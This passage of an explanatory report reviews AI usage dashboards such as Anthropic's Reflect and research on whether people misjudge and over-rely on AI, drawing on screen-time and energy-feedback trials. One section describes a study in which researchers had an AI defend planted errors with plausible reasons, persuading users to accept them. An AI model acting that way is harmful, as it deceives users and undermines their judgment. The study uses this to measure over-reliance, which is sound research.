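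Users could misjudge their savings even when the savings are large. In Study 2, people's predictions of how long tasks would take with AI were too short by about the same amount whether AI helped or not. They were 39 seconds too short for easy tasks, where AI was slower, and 47 seconds too short for difficult tasks, where it was faster on average.

On longer work, the developers in METR's first trial made an error much larger than 40 seconds. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, their estimate afterwards implied that AI had saved them 20 minutes, when it had added 19. An error of 40 seconds or so would hardly matter on a task that long if it came only from forgetting the time it takes to write a prompt and read the reply.

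We don't know whether people make errors like this with today's models. When METR published its survey in May 2026, the only study it knew of that had compared people's own estimates with measured savings on the same work was its own 2025 trial. People may now underestimate the savings instead. For example, someone who formed her opinion of AI in 2025 and has barely used it since could now expect far too little of it.

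When AI saves a lot of time, a wrong estimate is less likely to lead people to use it when they shouldn't, but it can still lead to other bad decisions. Suppose a job takes the bookkeeper ten hours by hand and five with the assistant, but she believes it takes only three with the assistant. She is right to use it, but if she quotes the client a fixed price based on three hours' work, she won't be paid for the other two.

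## What do usage dashboards show people, and how do they react?

The bookkeeper can't rely on her memory to know how she uses her assistant, but her chat history contains almost everything she has asked it. Developers and researchers have begun to build usage dashboards from such histories.

### What the products display

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, launched a dashboard called Reflect in July 2026. It covers the past one, three, six or 12 months of chats, according to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026). According to the help page from the launch, Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, the report opens with a written summary, followed by the user's most active day, peak hour and total number of conversations, and then a chart of daily activity and a breakdown of topics by percentage.

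Reflect also occasionally asks users questions, such as which task they would like to keep doing themselves even if Claude were faster. Users can set quiet hours or a break reminder, and can dismiss both. At launch, Anthropic said it would soon add a view of how much time people spend with Claude. It also planned to include conversations in Cowork, its agent for office tasks. The launch version left out both Cowork and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so people who gave their biggest jobs to either one would not have seen those jobs in the report.

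Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude* compared the dashboard to a mix of Spotify's yearly recap, Wrapped, and Apple's Screen Time. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) noted that chatbots raise similar questions about healthy use to social media, but with more intimate data. However, some of Reflect's suggestions recommend features such as projects, which save users from explaining the same background again, instead of encouraging them to use Claude less.

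OpenAI's "Your Year with ChatGPT", released in December 2025, is a yearly recap similar to Spotify Wrapped. It mixes usage statistics and themes with awards, a poem and a picture based on the person's chats.

Some reports on AI use at work go to managers. Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* describes analytics that show administrators how their organisation uses Claude and what that costs. Reflect wasn't available on Anthropic's team and enterprise plans at launch, so employees couldn't see recaps of their own use on those plans.

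### The same recap for a good assistant and a bad one

Suppose the bookkeeper's recap shows 200 conversations in a month, 125 about emails and 75 about tax. It also shows that her busiest day was a Tuesday and her peak hour was ten in the morning. If her assistant gets 55% of tax questions right, she received about 34 wrong tax answers. If it gets 95% right, she received about four. The recap would be identical in both cases, so it gives her no reason to change her belief about how good the assistant is.

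One exception is that if she caught several errors and stopped asking about tax, the topic breakdown would show the drop. That wouldn't help her much, because she would already know about the errors.

The breakdown is more useful if she also has accuracy figures from elsewhere. If she knows that the assistant gets 95% of emails and 55% of tax questions right, she can work out that she received about six bad emails and 34 bad tax answers, and spend more of her checking time on the tax answers.

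Reflect comes closest to measuring reliance with a set of cards on four skills. One of them, "discernment", covers how the user weighs Claude's answers. Anthropic's example is a report that someone often rewrites email drafts in her own voice. Unlike a count of conversations, this describes what she does with the answers. But it doesn't show whether the drafts needed rewriting, so she can't tell from this whether she is correcting real faults or wasting time.

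She also has to decide how much to trust the recap. Claude writes the summary and works out the topic percentages, and Anthropic warns that these can be inaccurate.

### Asking to be told, or asking for help

The most detailed study of how people react to such a report is by Cheng and colleagues, who were interested in subjective personal questions. They distinguish between using an AI as an "oracle", which supplies a judgment or decision, and using it for help in reaching one's own. Their tool sorts requests into eight roles, which it described to participants in these words:

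| Purpose of the request | "Tell me what to think or do" | "Help me work it out myself" |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Tell me what something means | Explain a topic or perspective |
| Judging right and wrong | Judge whether I was right | Lay out my options |
| Choosing what to do | Decide what I should do | Map out approaches I could take |
| Writing | Draft or word things for me | Polish my writing |

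A ninth category holds everything else, including factual questions, fiction and messages that only give background. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the sorting. To test it, two expert annotators independently sorted 219 messages, and each agreed with the model on more than 70% of them. Random sorting into nine categories would produce agreement about 11% of the time. Researchers usually correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

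κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model's 70% agreement with human labels corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators agreed with each other about equally well (0.67), so the model sorted messages roughly as well as a person. That is good for such a subjective task, but a person would still dispute about 30% of the labels.

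Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of messages, but one-sided errors don't. Suppose 60% of someone's personal requests are "tell me" requests. If the model mislabels 20% of her "help me" requests and only 5% of her "tell me" requests, her report will show 65%, however long her history is. Participants shared only the labels, not their conversations, so the researchers couldn't check those labels for errors like this.

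The labels also cover more than their wording suggests. Asking the AI to write a text message cancelling plans counts as "tell me what to think or do", even if the person has already decided to cancel. The bookkeeper might see a high figure for that label mostly because the assistant drafts her emails.

### Who took part and what they saw

Of the 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified because they used ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters and had had more than 50 conversations with a chatbot. They then had to request their data, wait a day or more for it to arrive and upload it to the tool. Only 52 finished, so 63% dropped out. The people who stayed were probably more curious about their own habits than those who dropped out, or less worried about what the data would reveal. Either could have made them more receptive to the report.

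Before uploading anything, participants ranked the roles by how often they had used AI in each. The tool then analysed 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026, and showed each participant five screens:

1. how much they used AI in each area of life, such as work or relationships
2. how those areas had changed over time
3. the balance between "tell me" and "help me" requests in each area
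4. how that balance had changed over time
5. their most common roles and areas for each of the two kinds of request

The screens included examples from the participant's own messages, so people could see what the labels referred to.

Only 12 of the 52 participants had correctly named their most frequent role, while random guesses among the eight roles would have been right for six or seven. Participants also underestimated their common "tell me" roles more often than their common "help me" roles. When a "tell me" role was among a participant's three most common, that person had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 48% of the time, compared with 17% for "help me" roles. Asking the AI to decide what to do was the most common role in the data, but participants had ranked it fourth.

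Part of the mismatch may come from the survey, although people do misjudge their use of AI in other settings, where they underestimated how often they would use it for simple tasks. Participants ranked the "help me" role of getting "more information to make a judgment" second, but it came second to last in the data. Someone who had asked about mortgage rates before buying a house could reasonably have chosen that description, but the tool would have classified the question as factual and left it out. The survey also asked about the past six months, whereas some histories went back years. If the comparison used the full histories, some people may have described their current habits correctly and still not matched the data.

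### Surprise, discomfort and plans to change

Participants then rated the report on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement about the report | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| I learned something new | 6.12 |
| It was personally useful | 5.98 |
| It accurately reflected how I use AI | 5.94 |
| Parts of it surprised me | 5.33 |
| It made me think more carefully about how I use AI | 4.83 |

The statement closest to a change in behaviour had the lowest average rating and the most varied responses. The high accuracy rating is encouraging, since participants could compare the labels with their own messages. But people tend to accept general descriptions of themselves as accurate, which psychologists call the Barnum effect, and no participant received someone else's report for comparison.

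In their written comments, 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. One said they "felt a little gross" about how often they had asked what to do. Another wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" That person may have misread the figure. The balance compares "tell me" requests only with "help me" requests, and across the study the two made up only about 29% of messages about work and learning. If this participant was typical, the 66% would be about 19% of their messages about work and learning. A percentage on a dashboard can easily give people a new false belief if they don't notice what it is a percentage of.

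When asked to describe one change they would make, 19 participants said they would rely less on AI for judgments and decisions. Sixteen of them planned to change how they made decisions, such as by trusting their instincts more, and three planned to prompt the AI differently. Seven people wanted to use AI for more things, six wanted to share less personal information, and six didn't plan to change anything. Because the question asked for a change, some of the 19 may not have thought of making one otherwise.

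After seeing the report, 25 participants said they used AI about as much as they wanted, 23 said they used it more than they wanted, and four said less. So a person can learn that she uses AI far more than she thought and still be happy with how much she uses it. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether anyone's behaviour changed for good, so the study shows only what people intended to do.

### Whose habits are they?

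People may see a personal usage report as a record of their own choices, but the assistant's behaviour also affects how they use it. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked to an AI that always affirmed them, one that challenged them or one that did neither. "Tell me" requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming AI, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the third. The difference is small, but participants had been randomly assigned to their chatbots.

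Another of their experiments suggests the same thing. In it, 520 people discussed a personal decision with an AI, but about half were told it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI made "tell me" requests in 20% of their messages, compared with 11% for the others. But in their first messages, before the AI had replied, the rates were 29.7% and 26.4%, and the difference wasn't significant. Much of the overall difference therefore seems to have developed during the conversation, perhaps because the AI replied in a different style when posing as a person.

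If an assistant's firm verdicts encourage people to ask for more of them, a user who dislikes her usage figures may do more to change them by adjusting her settings than by relying on willpower. She won't learn this from a report that shows only her side of the conversation.

### Three red flags for everyone

The tool in *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) makes stronger judgments about its users. It produced reports for 82 American adults from 48,495 conversations they had in 2025. Each report included statistics, topics, "red flags" for worrying patterns and "green flags" for good ones. The largest group of red flags was "over-reliance on AI for emotional and professional life management", which applied to 73.2% of participants.

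That figure is weak evidence of how common over-reliance is, because a language model reduced every participant's history to exactly three red flags and three green flags, and the researchers then grouped similar ones together. Even someone with excellent habits would have received three red flags. The largest group of green flags, for collaborative and ethical use, covered 76.8% of participants, and more than half of participants were in both that group and the over-reliance group.

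"Over-reliant" also has a different meaning in this study. Someone could be over-reliant by using AI as a substitute for a therapist, whether or not its advice was good. The tool could not detect over-reliance in the sense of following wrong answers, because it analysed only what users wrote, not the AI's replies.

The researchers also flagged 71 people for perfectionism, which often took the form of refining the AI's output again and again. The only measurement available to test this flag is the number of messages per conversation. Flagged users had a slightly higher mean than the other 11 people (7.1 against 6.4) but a lower median (5.0 against 5.8). This gives little reason to believe the flags were right, though the comparison group is too small to show that they were wrong.

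Participants nevertheless called their reports accurate and said they felt "seen". Fang and colleagues also found that people were surprised by how much they had disclosed to the AI, worried about being judged, and wanted tools to help them change their habits.

### Students and a live meter

Lau, Terzimehić and Kasneci (2026), in *PromptMirror*, gave 20 university students a dashboard of their chat histories and asked them to think aloud as they explored it. Its four views showed when and how often they used AI, the emotional tone of their messages and the AI's replies, the purposes of their requests, and word clouds of recurring topics.

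Some students noticed that they relied on AI more or less than they had believed, which the researchers call an "estimation gap". Others began discussing whether the answers were reliable and what else they could have consulted, although the dashboard didn't show them this. *PromptMirror* (2026), a summary from the researchers' university, TUM, adds that some students set themselves goals, and that students in an earlier focus group had asked for information about the quality and effectiveness of their conversations. None of the dashboard's four views measures that directly, since a friendly exchange can contain a wrong answer. Each student used the dashboard once, and the study didn't follow their later behaviour.

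Feedback can also arrive while people are still working. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) first had 47 people write about a short story, with an AI suggestion on screen for one of two tasks. They measured how much each text resembled the suggestion, partly by the share of distinct words the two had in common. This share averaged 10.8% for people who had seen the suggestion and 9.3% for those who hadn't, so much of the overlap arises because both texts are about the same story.

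The researchers then built an editor with bars that rise as a draft becomes more similar to AI text the writer has consulted, and watched four students use it. One student saw a bar jump after pasting something in. Another tried to lower the bars, and a third felt reassured because they were lower than expected. The fourth decided there was room to rely on the AI more.

These reactions from four users are only illustrations, but they show that people can respond to the same kind of feedback in opposite ways. They also show a risk that a writer trying to lower a bar will reword a good sentence to make it look less like the AI's, which improves the score but not the text. Welzel and Vincent call what they measure "adoption" and distinguish it from over-reliance, because copying a correct suggestion may be the right thing to do.

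### Can a log reveal over-reliance?

A log could record much more than a chat history does. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who worked with an AI that gave them false information. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task.

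The researchers had planted the errors themselves, so they could measure over-reliance directly. For the article and the trip, they counted how many of 11 and 20 planted errors survived in the person's final answer. For the survival items, they compared the person's rankings with and without the AI. They then divided the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches together. Of 154 groups, 54 passed checks on held-out data, and 18 of those were associated with clearly high or low over-reliance. They found five patterns:

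| Behaviour | People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Starting (article and trip) | No distinctive pattern | Read the task carefully first |
| Consulting the AI (survival) | Went back to its answer for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
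| Editing (article) | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Changed particular words and phrases |
| Hesitating (survival) | Paused, questioned the AI, then accepted its answer | No distinctive pattern |

The nine people in the last row questioned the AI, but it had been instructed to defend its errors with plausible reasons, and it persuaded them. They would have done better to check another source. A dashboard based on chat histories could easily count their questioning as good judgment, and it would miss any checking done elsewhere.

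Liu and colleagues acknowledge that haste, low motivation or a lack of knowledge could produce the same behaviour, and that they don't have enough data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. Each person also got only one score per task, so if someone edited one stretch carefully but missed many errors elsewhere, the careful editing was still counted as the behaviour of a person who over-relies heavily.

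Even a perfect record of these behaviours would show only how much a person checks. Suppose two people each paste 100 answers without reading them. If one person's assistant is right 95% of the time and the other's is right 55% of the time, the first person over-relies five times and the second 45 times, but their mouse and keyboard logs could be identical. The researchers in the study could identify harmful copying only because they knew where the errors were.

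Still, a record of checking might help the bookkeeper more than a record of use. If it showed that she edits most of her emails but pastes tax answers unchanged, she could see that she was checking least where mistakes do the most harm. She would need only a rough idea of the assistant's accuracy to draw that conclusion.

### What choices add to what people say

Dashboards are useful partly because people can't always describe their own behaviour or preferences. What people say they prefer often differs from what they choose, but some of the difference can come from how researchers measure the two.

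*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined this with PRISM, a public collection of conversations from late 2023. In it, 1,396 people said how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's responses, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models, usually comparing several answers to the same prompt.

Length had the strongest link with ratings of any feature the researchers measured, though the survey had no question about length. A response one standard deviation longer received about 5.6 more points out of 100, after allowing for its other features and the model that wrote it. People may have liked length itself, or longer answers may have contained more of what they wanted.

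Chen and colleagues found that people who said they valued a quality, such as being factual or creative, tended to favour the models that other participants saw as strong in it, though the link was modest. When they used computer measures of these qualities instead, people who cared more about a quality didn't give noticeably higher ratings to responses that scored well on it. But some of those measures were crude. The one for being "factual and informative", for example, counted numbers and capitalised words.

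A dashboard could show its users the same mistake. The bookkeeper might read that she claims to value accuracy but really rewards long answers, when the real problem is how the dashboard measures accuracy. The survey categories in Cheng and colleagues' study may have exaggerated the gap between belief and behaviour in a similar way.

Specific statements were more informative than general ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave less weight to length in their ratings. Similarly, the bookkeeper would reveal more about how she intends to use her assistant by saying "I want to check every tax figure over £500" than by saying "accuracy matters to me", and a log could show whether she checked them.

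Personal histories did little to improve predictions of which response someone would prefer. At best, personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general raised it by 1.11. But participants had a median of only six conversations each. The people in Fang and colleagues' study averaged 591 conversations in a year, which might reveal much more about them.

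### Thirteen choices against a written description

In an experiment on gambling, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted people's choices better from their earlier choices than from their written instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. Afterwards they made 13 new choices themselves, and the researchers tested how many of these Claude could predict from each source.

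| What the AI knew about the person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Choices had only a three-point advantage over instructions, but the AI could already predict 65% of choices without knowing anything about the person. Instructions raised that to 71%, and seeing some of the person's choices raised it to 74%. Choices from two well-chosen lottery pairs were enough to match the instructions. A description written by an AI did nearly as well as the choices, so the main problem seems to be that people find it hard to put their preferences into words.

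That suggests dashboards could do more than count usage. A report describing someone's choices might put into words a preference she had never managed to express, and she could then correct the description.

People were also poor judges of which method suited them. The choices predicted better for 46% of participants, the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the two AI agents to act for them, 56% picked the better one, leaving out the ties, not significantly more than the 50% expected by chance. They mostly picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were wrong. They had received no feedback on how either agent performed.

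### Choices that people would take back

The lottery experiment treats a person's later choices as the correct answers, so an agent that repeats that person's mistakes would score well. This matters most for the people whose choices were most useful to the AI.

Choices had an advantage over instructions mainly among people who violated expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so someone who follows the theory would choose the same prize both times. Choices had no significant advantage among people who never made such reversals, and the advantage grew by about 1.5 percentage points with each additional reversal.

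Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have preferences that are more complex and harder to describe. But some reversals could be errors that people would correct if someone pointed them out. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, made a similar pair of choices when the economist Maurice Allais put them to him, and on reflection decided he had made a mistake. Other people keep to their choices after hearing the argument, but the record of choices looks the same whether a reversal is an error or a real preference.

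The same doubt applies to a record of AI use. The bookkeeper may ask the assistant about tax because she thinks it worthwhile, or because the chat window was open and she was tired. A log would show that she chose the assistant but not whether she approves of the choice. In Cheng and colleagues' study, 23 of the 52 people said they used AI more than they would like, which is a good reason not to treat usage as proof of what people want.

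People's preferences can also depend on the question they are asked. Cheng and colleagues showed 200 people pairs of responses to personal questions, one that supplied a judgment and one from a model trained to leave the judgment to the user. People preferred the response with a judgment when asked which they liked better, but preferred the other when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. An assistant trained only on which response people liked better would learn to give more judgments, and its users' histories would then seem to show that they wanted judgments.

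But the opinions people form on reflection aren't necessarily more authentic than their choices. Someone who has just read that most of her requests were labelled "tell me what to think or do" may say she wants to change because the label sounds embarrassing. She might have been content with the same figures under a kinder label, such as "saved time on routine decisions".

For tax questions, the bookkeeper can settle whether she relies on the assistant too much by checking how often its answers were right and whether using them saved her time. That test doesn't depend on her habits or how she feels about them. If she asks the assistant whether to drop a difficult client, there may be no right answer to compare its advice with, and whether she relies on it too much depends partly on how she wants to make such decisions.

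## Does seeing one's own record change later behaviour?

Nineteen of the 52 people who saw a report on their personal AI use said they would rely on AI less for judgments and decisions. To find out whether such plans last, researchers would have to show the report to a random half of a group, log everyone's AI use, and compare the two halves some weeks later. There appears to be no published trial of this kind. The closest evidence comes from studies of phone use, health and household electricity use.

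### What studies of AI users have tested

*From Perception to Action* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. Eleven people from the researchers' personal and professional networks spent five days using a chatbot with a dashboard of its energy use, while software logged every prompt and dashboard visit. All five features being tested were on by default, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Participants also answered daily questions about their awareness of energy use, which may have influenced them.

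Other studies changed how people used AI by different means. In *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025), the requests that 18 students made to a chatbot changed significantly after a teaching intervention, while a comparison group's requests fluctuated in no clear direction. Students can learn from teaching what to do differently, but they may not learn that from a usage report. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment with 625 ChatGPT users, all of whom had said they would give up AI for $40 a week. Money can stop people from using AI for two weeks, but that is little evidence of how a chart would affect their use.

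Students in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) rated summaries of their AI sessions as helpful, but people can find a summary helpful without changing their behaviour.

### Screen time

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) followed 1,933 American adults who had installed an app that logged their phone use and displayed daily and weekly totals. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes a day at the start. They let a random group set daily limits for themselves. They also paid an independently chosen random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

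| | Daily use of the six apps, relative to people without the limits or payment |
|---|---|
| Optional limits, over 12 weeks | 22 minutes lower |
| Payment, while it lasted | 56 minutes lower |
| Payment, in the three weeks after it ended | 19 minutes lower |
| Payment, in the three weeks after that | 12 minutes lower |

All participants could see their totals, including the control group, who received neither limits nor payments. The control group had the tracking app open for about a minute a day, and their phone use stayed fairly steady throughout. Yet about 40% of all participants had said at the start that they would like to reduce their phone use by more than a fifth, according to *Digital addiction*, a later summary by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026).

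This suggests that seeing the totals did little, but the evidence is indirect because nobody was randomly denied the display. The experiment began in April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, and phone use might have risen without the display. Participants also had the app during the baseline period, so the data would not show any drop when they first saw their totals.

A smaller trial had similar results. In *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction* (Zimmermann and Sobolev, 2023), 112 students turned their phone screens grey, set time limits or only tracked their use. Grey screens reduced screen time immediately, and limits reduced it less and more gradually. The students who only tracked their use did not reduce it, according to an earlier conference paper on the trial, *Digital Nudges for Screen Time Reduction* (2021).

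Loid, Täht and Rozgonjuk (2020) randomly divided 73 people into three groups, two of which used a tracking app. After three weeks, one of the app groups began receiving notifications based on their own patterns of use. Over the next month, the notifications did not reduce screen time or how often people checked their phones. But with about 24 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, of around 0.8 standard deviations.

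None of these trials logged people's use while hiding the totals from them, so none can isolate the effect of usage feedback. They do suggest that people who can see their totals often carry on as before. Even tools that do more than display a total seem to have modest effects. *Designing KRIYA* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Roffarello and De Russis that found digital self-control tools, such as timers, had small to medium effects on time spent on distracting technologies.

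AI may differ from social media in how many people want to use it less. Participants in the phone experiment would ideally have cut their Facebook use by 22% on average, but they didn't want to change how much they used email, news or maps. The bookkeeper probably sees her assistant as more like email. Someone who talks to a chatbot for company every evening might see it as more like Facebook, and a usage report might affect that person more.

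### Tracking progress towards a goal

Tracking looks more effective in research on people who are pursuing a goal. Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, combined 138 randomised experiments with almost 20,000 participants. Many concerned health goals such as losing weight, exercising more or controlling blood pressure. The researchers measured effects as

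d = (average in the monitoring group − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

Prompting people to monitor their progress improved goal attainment by 0.40 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person in the monitoring group did better than about 66% of the comparison group. Adjusting for studies that may have gone unpublished reduced the effect to 0.19 standard deviations, or about 58%. Harkin and colleagues think this adjustment may be too severe, because such adjustments can underestimate an effect when results vary as widely as these did.

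The effect was only 0.19 when people monitored their progress privately, compared with 0.47 when they reported it to someone and 0.55 when they monitored it in public. These figures come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. But a personal AI dashboard is usually private, so 0.19 is probably the better guide to its effect.

The results also depended on what people monitored. Some of the experiments had them track a behaviour, such as what they ate, and others had them track an outcome, such as their weight.

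| | Effect on behaviour | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| People monitored their behaviour | 0.79 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| People monitored outcomes | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.62 |

The two non-significant figures rest on only eight and four studies, so they are rough. Still, they suggest a problem for AI dashboards. A count of conversations records behaviour, so it might lead the bookkeeper to have fewer conversations without making her tax returns any more accurate.

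There are other reasons to expect a smaller effect from an AI usage report. People in these experiments generally knew which direction was better. For example, a patient with high blood pressure wants a lower reading, but someone who opens a recap of her AI use may have no goal. Many of the experiments also combined monitoring with goal setting, planning or advice, and several of these additions made the effects larger.

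### Comparing people with their neighbours

The largest trials of personal usage feedback concern household electricity. The company Opower mailed people reports comparing their energy use with that of similar homes nearby. *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) analysed randomised trials with 600,000 households and found that the reports cut energy use by an average of 2.0%. Savings ranged from 1.4% to 3.3% between utilities, according to *Opower*, a summary of the trials by the research centre J-PAL.

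If a report on AI use also cut use by 2%, the bookkeeper would have 196 conversations a month instead of 200. The 2% cut in electricity use was about 0.04 standard deviations, so the screen-time trials with around a hundred people would almost certainly have missed an effect of that size.

*The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) measures how long the savings lasted in 234,000 households at three utilities. At the one utility that recorded electricity use daily, households cut their use by 1% to 1.3% within about two weeks of the first report. Those who received quarterly reports then lost about half of that saving within two months, and cut their use again when the next report arrived. Allcott and Rogers call this "action and backsliding". After four reports, the immediate reaction was less than a fifth as large, but the overall saving kept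 growing and reached about 3% in the second year.

After about two years, the researchers stopped the reports for a random subset of households. Those households' savings shrank by only 10% to 20% a year. Households that kept receiving reports saved 50% to 60% more than those whose reports had stopped, so the reports were still having an effect. Repeated reports seem to have led households from short bursts of effort to habits, or to purchases such as efficient light bulbs. Households that received reports joined the utilities' energy-saving schemes slightly more often (48 per 1,000 at one utility, against 44), but this explained little of the saving.

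If AI reports work similarly, a single yearly recap may have little lasting effect, while a monthly one might gradually build a habit. In the days after a recap, the bookkeeper could also make a change that doesn't depend on her motivation, such as giving the assistant a permanent instruction to cite official guidance in every tax answer.

But the energy reports also included advice and comparisons with neighbours, so the trials didn't isolate the effect of showing households their own figures. The reports arrived by post unrequested, and only about 2% of households opted out. Using less electricity also saves money, whereas using AI less can mean a task takes longer. However, AI use may be easier to cut back, which favours AI dashboards. A person decides to start each conversation with a chatbot, while much of a home's electricity goes to heating, cooling and refrigerators that run in the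 background.

### From the chart to the next conversation

A recap can change what the bookkeeper does about tax only if she notices the figure, accepts it, wants to change, makes a plan, and remembers the plan the next time she opens the assistant. If 80% of the people who reached each step completed it, about a third would complete all five.

Many people never look at their own record. Harkin and colleagues describe an "ostrich problem", in which people avoid information about their progress, and suggest that this is why prompting people to monitor themselves increased monitoring so much (d = 1.98). Far fewer people are likely to see a dashboard they have to open than a letter delivered to their home.

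Fewer people seem to drop out because they reject the figure. People who received AI usage reports mostly rated them accurate. In the phone experiment, the control group saw their average use for the past three weeks just before predicting their future use, and could earn up to $5 for an accurate prediction. They underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, or 4%. They seem to have accepted the figure but expected to use their phones slightly less in future.

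Others accept the figure and see no reason to change. In the phone experiment, 42% said they used their phones the right amount, and about half of the people who saw a report on their personal AI use said the same about AI. Some of them may be right, so this doesn't necessarily mean the feedback failed.

People are much more likely to make a plan if someone helps them. Only 23% of participants in the phone experiment said beforehand that they were moderately or very interested in time limits. But after surveys guided them through setting limits, 89% of those offered them set at least one that would restrict their usual use. Allcott and colleagues think the limits would have had less effect without this guidance.

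The evidence of losses is strongest for the last step, from plan to behaviour. The limits people set would have cut their earlier phone use by 53 minutes a day across all apps if they had kept to them strictly. Their use of the six main apps fell by only 22 minutes a day, mostly because they postponed the limits when they reached them, and about 12 minutes a day moved to other apps. Someone who limits their use of one chatbot could just as easily open another.

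Psychologists call this the intention–behaviour gap. Harkin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 47 experiments in which medium-to-large changes in people's intentions produced only small-to-medium changes in their behaviour. The backsliding between energy reports looks like the same problem. Forgetting may not fully explain it, because the reminder notifications in Loid and colleagues' trial didn't help, though that trial was small. People may also remember the plan and decide to ignore it.

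These studies measured how people intended to use AI in one group, and phone or energy use in others. They can't show how many AI users would drop out at each step, but they are a good reason not to count a stated plan as a change in behaviour.

### How feedback can backfire

Showing light users how they compare with other people can lead them to use more. The Decision Lab's *How Social Norms Messaging Reduced Energy Usage by up to 1.72 kWh/Day* summarises an experiment in which some households learned only how their electricity use compared with the average. Those above the average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, but those below it increased theirs by 0.89. When the message also expressed approval of low use, households below the average kept their use roughly steady.

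The same could happen with AI. If a recap showed the bookkeeper that the average user has 300 conversations a month, her 200 might seem modest, and she might stop worrying about the 75 that concern tax. If most people accept answers too readily, showing users the average will make that seem normal.

Feedback can also reassure people without any comparison. Harkin and colleagues mention a trial in which people who monitored their sun exposure with an ultraviolet meter spent more time in the sun, took fewer precautions and got more sunburn than people without a meter. Perhaps the readings were lower than they had feared, so they felt safe staying out. Likewise, one of the students who tried a live meter of AI similarity decided there was room to rely on the AI more.

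A usage figure can become a score that people try to raise or lower for its own sake. *When Less Is More* (2026) studied a firm that set its employees a target of 200 queries to an AI assistant. First-time use of the assistant rose sharply, but employees also gamed the target substantially and found it a heavy burden. Sales increased among the employees whose individual output the researchers could observe, but the researchers couldn't tell from the queries whether employees used the answers.

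An employer's target puts far more pressure on people than a private chart does. Dashboard designers face a dilemma because monitoring had its largest effects when other people could see the results, but that visibility also gives people a reason to game them. Private scores can have drawbacks too. *Designing KRIYA* describes criticism that designs built around numbers lead people to see a missed target as a personal failure when their circumstances may have changed. For example, a bookkeeper who uses her assistant twice as much in the month before a tax deadline hasn't necessarily lost control of a habit.

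### Using AI less and using it better

Nearly all the feedback trials above measured success as a reduction in something, such as screen time or electricity use. That measure suits AI use less well. In the high-school study, students who made more requests to the chatbot tended to score lower on the midterm exam (a correlation of −0.50), but this may be because struggling students ask for more help, and taking that help away could make their scores worse.

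*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* found that people who gave up AI for two weeks were less lonely, although most participants used it for practical purposes. A person might reasonably use AI less for that reason, even if every answer she received was correct.

The number of conversations is a poor guide if the bookkeeper's aim is better tax work. Suppose she has been accepting all 75 of the assistant's tax answers each month, and 55% are right. As before, she gets 85% of tax questions right on her own, and a check catches 80% of the assistant's errors, so she redoes those questions by hand.

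| What she changes | Conversations in her recap | Tax questions she gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 34 |
| Writes 60 more emails by hand | 140 | 34 |
| Stops asking about tax | 125 | 11 |
| Checks every tax answer | 200 | 11 |

Writing more emails by hand cuts her AI use by 30% but doesn't improve her tax work. If she checks the AI's tax answers, she removes about two-thirds of the errors and spends nearly nine hours less a month than she would answering all 75 questions by hand. Her recap would show no change from this checking.

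## Does feedback improve decisions about when to rely on AI?

The bookkeeper could cut her tax errors by checking every answer, but knowing which ones to check would save her time. A trial of feedback should therefore test whether people follow the AI when they should. Many scores don't measure this, because they also improve when people simply follow the AI more often.

### Following more or choosing better

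Researchers often have people answer a question, see the AI's answer and then decide whether to change their own. Two ratios describe what people do when the two answers differ:

relative AI reliance = switches to a right AI answer ÷ times the person was wrong and the AI was right

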